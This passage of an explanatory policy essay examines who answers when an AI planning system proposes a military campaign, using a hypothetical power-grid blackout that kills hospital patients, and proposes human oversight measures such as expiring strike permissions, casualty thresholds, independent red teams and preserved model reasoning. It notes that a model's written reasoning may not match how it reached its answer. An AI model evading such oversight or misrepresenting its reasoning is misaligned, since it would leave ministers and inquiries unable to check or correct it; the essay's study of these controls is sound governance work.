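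A leader also cannot win support in advance by promising that someone will be held accountable for mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on insurgents in Nigeria. Only 7% of those given no information about errors preferred the autonomous drone. Some participants read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and others also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The promise of accountability did not make participants more likely to choose the autonomous drone. But when the remote-controlled drone was described as modestly more likely to make such mistakes, the odds of choosing the autonomous one were about ten times higher than when the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57%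 thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. At least before anything has gone wrong, people seem to care more about whether a drone kills the wrong people than about who will be held accountable if it does.

Carro and Lagnado's first two stories point to a worrying incentive. A leader who asks only for a ceasefire and lets the system run the campaign may receive less blame for a blackout than one who reads the plan and approves it. Kneer and Christen's case of the general suggests that this protection is unreliable, but leaders may believe in it anyway. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions cited by Ozer and colleagues, Albright found that a lenient algorithmic recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges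 expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. Ministers who share that expectation could delegate too much, even if the public would never excuse them for it.

Ozer and colleagues advise officials to be able to explain why an algorithm's output persuaded them. Officials can do this without understanding the algorithm's mathematics, by asking how the output would change if one fact were different. The minister could usefully have compared the forecast for Plan A with a forecast for the same plan with the hospitals' power left on.

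## Arranging in advance for someone to answer

An inquiry into Plan A could use only the records somebody had kept, and could fairly blame only people who had real authority at the time. A government that wants someone to answer for a machine's plan therefore has to make most of the arrangements before adopting the plan. Five steps would help, though all take time and officials can treat any of them as a formality.

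### Five steps before adopting a plan

The government should name one person who answers for the plan. Parliament then knows whom to call, and that person has a reason to ask awkward questions early. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that, when everyone has perfect information, the only group decision procedures that always leave some individual responsible are "elected dictatorships", in which the group in effect hands the outcome to one person. No wartime cabinet has perfect information, but the result helps explain why a committee that approves a plan jointly can leave nobody to answer for it.

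Naming someone to answer for a plan can make that person too cautious. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have long argued that it approves drugs too slowly because people blame it for deaths from a bad drug but not for deaths while a good one awaits approval. A named minister might reject a good plan for the same reason, and Filler warns that refusing to use AI that could reduce civilian harm may itself be a moral failure. Naming someone achieves nothing if that person cannot refuse the plan, as when the government names a colonel to answer for a choice that ministers make.

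The named person should also write down, in their own words, why they are adopting the plan. A minister who can't explain in one sentence how the blackout will help end the war will discover that problem before the first strike. Britain has a similar rule for public money. The senior official in each ministry answers personally to parliament for its spending, and if that official objects to a project as poor value, the minister can go ahead only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. A chief planner who could not explain the blackout could likewise ask for a written direction to include it. Writing the reasons takes a busy person an hour or two, and lawyers will advise vagueness because a prosecutor might read them. The exercise fails if the staff or the planning system writes the reasons instead. A language model would probably write a more persuasive page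 than most ministers, so somebody should question the minister in person about the reasons given.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person who sets limits and stopping conditions in advance is already carrying out a responsibility, so nobody needs to assign it afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that commanders tie a drone's autonomy to its certified abilities and to areas of the battlefield that they have graded by risk and opened for a fixed time. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, would require a human decision whenever an operation reaches a defined escalation threshold. For a campaign, the safest limit is a permission that expires. If the authority to strike the grid lapsed every seven days, the strikes would stop unless the minister renewed it.

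The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. If the forecast of 1,500 deaths for Plan A covered 60 days, it amounted to 25 a day. The war killed 6,000 people in nine months, or about 22 a day, so a limit on the daily average might never have stopped anything. A limit of 1,500 total deaths would have taken effect around day 68 if the deaths were spread evenly. A separate limit on hospital deaths would have taken effect in week three, when the reports came in. Limits can also halt strikes that were about to work, and an enemy who learns of them can exploit them. A limit fails if leaders simply raise it when they reach it, so raising one should require new written reasons.

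An independent group should argue against the plan. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, explain that criticism beforehand matters so much in this field because, when advice to start a war fails, nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise. A code's failure, by contrast, can come to light because the enemy reads the message and acts on it. The group needs days rather than hours, people with security clearance, and a way to reach the minister without going through the planning staff. It should also use a different AI model, since two copies of the same one are likely to share mistakes. Even then, its dissent could become a ritual. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023.

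Someone other than the supplier should hold the records, perhaps a national audit office, because a supplier with the only logs of its own system controls the evidence about its own mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also want the Pentagon to preserve the model's written reasoning in readable form. That would help an inquiry, but the steps a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its answer. The records must also include names because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, current technical protocols can show that an AI agent was authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. An archive of war plans would attract spies, and it is of little use if leaders make the decision on channels it doesn't record. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, a messaging app, with some messages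 set to delete themselves. The public found out only because one of the officials had accidentally added a journalist.

### What existing rules require

Several governments already have rules on who answers for military AI. The clearest are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every AI capability and states that accountability "cannot be transferred to a technology". The officer can delegate tasks but remains accountable, and other officials still answer for their own contributions.

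| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover planning software? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian policy settings | In force | Yes, with all other defence AI | The official in charge of the capability at its current stage |
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force since its 2023 revision | No, only weapon systems | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
| Britain's JSP 936 | In force since 2024 | Yes | Commanders, with owners for particular risks |
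| Political Declaration of 2023 | A political commitment, not a treaty | Yes | States, through a "responsible human chain of command and control" |

The Australian rule would not settle who answers for Plan A. As a system moves from purchase into service, the role of Accountable Officer passes from one person to another, with each handover documented. The officer therefore answers for the software, not for the decision to black out a city. The policy applies to the department and the armed forces, but not to the minister.

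The American directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies only to weapons. The House's defence bill would extend the directive to decision-support systems, as would Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose that the Pentagon designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets.

JSP 936 puts into practice British principles that call for "clearly defined lines of human control, accountability, and risk ownership", in the words of *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*. A training case for British defence teams, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, closely resembles Plan A. In it, a commander follows an AI system's strategic recommendation, based on bad data, and causes heavy civilian casualties. Under the case's conclusion, developers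 and the armed forces share responsibility while commanders "remain ultimately accountable", but how to divide that responsibility is left open. Müller and colleagues cite a critic who calls JSP 936 "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and objects that it treats civilian deaths as a trade-off. They also point out that the 2023 Declaration does not distinguish between using AI to decide on a war and using it to fight one.

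None of the four rules names the politician who adopts a war plan. A government that wants that politician to answer for the plan has to add its own rule saying so.

### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Naming someone in advance to answer for an AI system's decisions may only mean choosing a scapegoat early, but Sienknecht (2024) defends the practice in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*. She calls it proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it, such as an AI system. She is writing about decisions to go to war, but the idea applies equally well to a campaign plan. She argues that the more autonomy the system has, the denser the network of these relationships around it must be. She proposes an AI oversight body within the decision-making process to create the conditions for particular people to take on this responsibility.

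Champagne and Tonkens had already proposed a blunter version, "blank check" responsibility, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013). A senior commander or politician would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did, as a condition of holding the post. They compare this person to a patient who consents to an operation and so accepts its risks.

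Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame implies fault. If the commander took every proper care, blaming them is unfair despite a promise made beforehand. If the commander was careless, the promise is redundant because people can blame them without it. Criminal law does punish some offences without proof of fault, but Kiener notes that most are minor and carry little stigma, whereas killing civilians carries a great deal. He thinks a person can instead take on answerability, a duty to account for the harm even if they do not deserve blame for it.

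Kiener is right about blank checks, but a promise is not always redundant, because accepting a job creates duties. An official who agreed to check what a plan will do to hospitals is at fault for not asking about the generators, while a colleague who made no such agreement may not be. So it is fair to blame people for failing in specific duties that they accepted and had the means to perform, but someone who agrees only to take responsibility for the outcome, with no power over it, is a scapegoat.

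Sienknecht's oversight body should have to pass the same test. If its members had the power to delay Plan A for a day, send someone to find out about the generators and see the casualty reports, they could fairly answer for failing to do so. A body that could only sign a form would make it easier for the minister to avoid blame. A committee also brings back the problem of many hands, unless each member is responsible for a specific question, such as how often the system's forecasts had come true.

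The duties must also be ones a person can perform. Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* criticises the Pentagon's principle of responsibility for its unrealistic expectation that all commanders will understand how AI systems work. It is more realistic to require commanders to have a system tested than to require them to understand it.

### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

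*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" is misguided because it assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Command is broader than control. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead, while control covers only part of what subordinates do. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces profess to follow, the commander sets the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose.

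Hepworth and colleagues have robots in mind, but the idea suits strategy fairly well. Before seeing any plan, a minister can set a ceasefire as the aim, require that hospitals keep their electricity, and state how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Those instructions also make proxy responsibility more meaningful, because the minister then answers for choices he or she actually made.

Mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines satisfy several of its principles only in some contexts. A staff officer ordered to bring about a ceasefire knows without being told that patients on ventilators matter. A planning system may not take them into account, so the minister has to spell out much more, and will probably forget something. An army can also put a staff officer on trial for abusing its trust, but it can't do that to a machine.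 A machine given the same freedom as a human subordinate therefore needs stricter limits and more testing.

### When no individual is guilty

Even with all of this in place, people may die through mistakes for which nobody deserves prison, but the state can still be responsible. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the acts of a state's organs, including its ministries and armed forces, count as the state's own. Malik and colleagues point out that writers on autonomous systems more often turn to Article 8, which concerns people outside the state and sets a very strict test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the acts of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua could not all be attributed to the United States, even though it had financed and equipped them and selected targets for them. That test does not apply when an army carries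 out its own government's plan, whether a general or a machine came up with it.

The state, too, is responsible only if it broke international law, but it can breach many of its duties without anyone having a guilty mind. If the approval of Plan A breached the duty to take feasible precautions, as it probably did, the government owes reparation for the resulting harm even if every individual is acquitted. Obtaining that reparation can take many years. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm in a war that had ended in 2003, and Uganda owed the money to the Congolese government, not directly to victims.

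If a state broke no rule, the victims have no legal remedy. In other work, Crootof proposes a law of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the conduct was lawful. States could no longer treat such accidents as free, and victims would get some formal recognition. The main objection is that payment could come to look like a licence to kill civilians. A state defending itself lawfully might also owe more than the aggressor if it fought in cities.

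Compensation would deter carelessness more strongly if the payment for each death were larger. After the Kunduz strike, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the 900 hospital deaths in the example would cost $5.4 million, roughly the price of a few Tomahawk missiles. In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to the families of 248 Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. At that average, the hospital deaths would cost about $224 million, which might be enough to concern a finance ministry.

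A government might prefer to pay only when it has been negligent, and could then argue that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. Blycha and colleagues have a good answer from civil law, which requires that the kind of harm be foreseeable, but not exactly how it will happen. People can foresee the risk that an AI system may do something unexpected.

### What suppliers owe

American law protects military suppliers from most lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Crootof notes that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the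 losses from defects instead.

An AI planner does not fit the *Boyle* rule well. The government can specify a helicopter hatch in detail, but it can hardly have approved a precise design for a commercial language model that it started using a month after release. Enemy civilians who sued would face another obstacle. When relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Vincennes's combat system, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care in wartime to those against whom the armed forces direct force. Courts still disagree about how far contractors' immunity extends, especially if a contractor broke its instructions.

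Since lawsuits put little pressure on suppliers, most of the pressure has to come from the contract. It should oblige the supplier to report known flaws, identify every version in use and hand over what an inquiry needs. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data at Minab, so the contract should also specify who checks the data.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows how hard it is for a supplier to impose limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Crootof sees this as punishing a contractor for warning that its product was not fit for a purpose. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court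 upheld another by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government's concern is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the designation, because a company that can alter or restrict a planning model during a campaign can influence a war without answering to any voter. But the company also knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone, and Crootof notes that contractors seldom play down what their products can do. A government that punishes a contractor for admitting a product's limits discourages others from doing the same. The better arrangement would require the supplier to report weaknesses to the ministry and to an independent body, but give it no power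 to change the model during operations without notice. A minister who overrode the warning would have to do so in writing. Suppliers should remain free to refuse a contract, but a government can't rely on their refusals for protection, since neither of Anthropic's two limits would have kept Claude from proposing a blackout.

### The example campaign with these steps in place

Suppose the government had taken all five steps before asking for a plan. The minister is the named person, and the instructions to the system require that hospitals keep their power. The system returns a version of Plan A with a 66% chance of a ceasefire instead of 70%. The group arguing against the plan compares the two versions and asks the minister what the extra four percentage points are worth.

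According to the final figures, the war killed 4,500 more civilians than the system had forecast. If failure causes about that many extra deaths, raising the chance of success by four points saves roughly 180 lives on average. The blackout is then worth including only if it kills fewer than 180 patients, and nobody in the ministry could have given that assurance without checking the generators. The minister might still have chosen the blackout, but would have had to sign a page explaining why. Most ministers would probably have chosen the plan without it, which had a 66% chance of success, and most of the 900 patients would probably have lived.

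If the minister had insisted on the blackout, the permission would have lapsed every seven days. The first two renewals might have gone through, since no reports of deaths had arrived. Headquarters had such reports by the third renewal, and a rule requiring it to send them to the minister the same day would have removed the week's delay. The strikes would probably have ended in week three instead of week five. A prosecutor would have had a much easier case against a minister who renewed the permission after receiving a report that patients were dying.

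The ceasefire might still have failed. A plan with a 66% chance of success fails about one time in three, and these steps don't make a system better at predicting an enemy government. But on day 60 the minister would have had to give new reasons for continuing the war, and the prime minister would have had to take them to parliament. The government would also have owed the families of any patients who died an explanation and a payment, and it could have set aside the money before the war.
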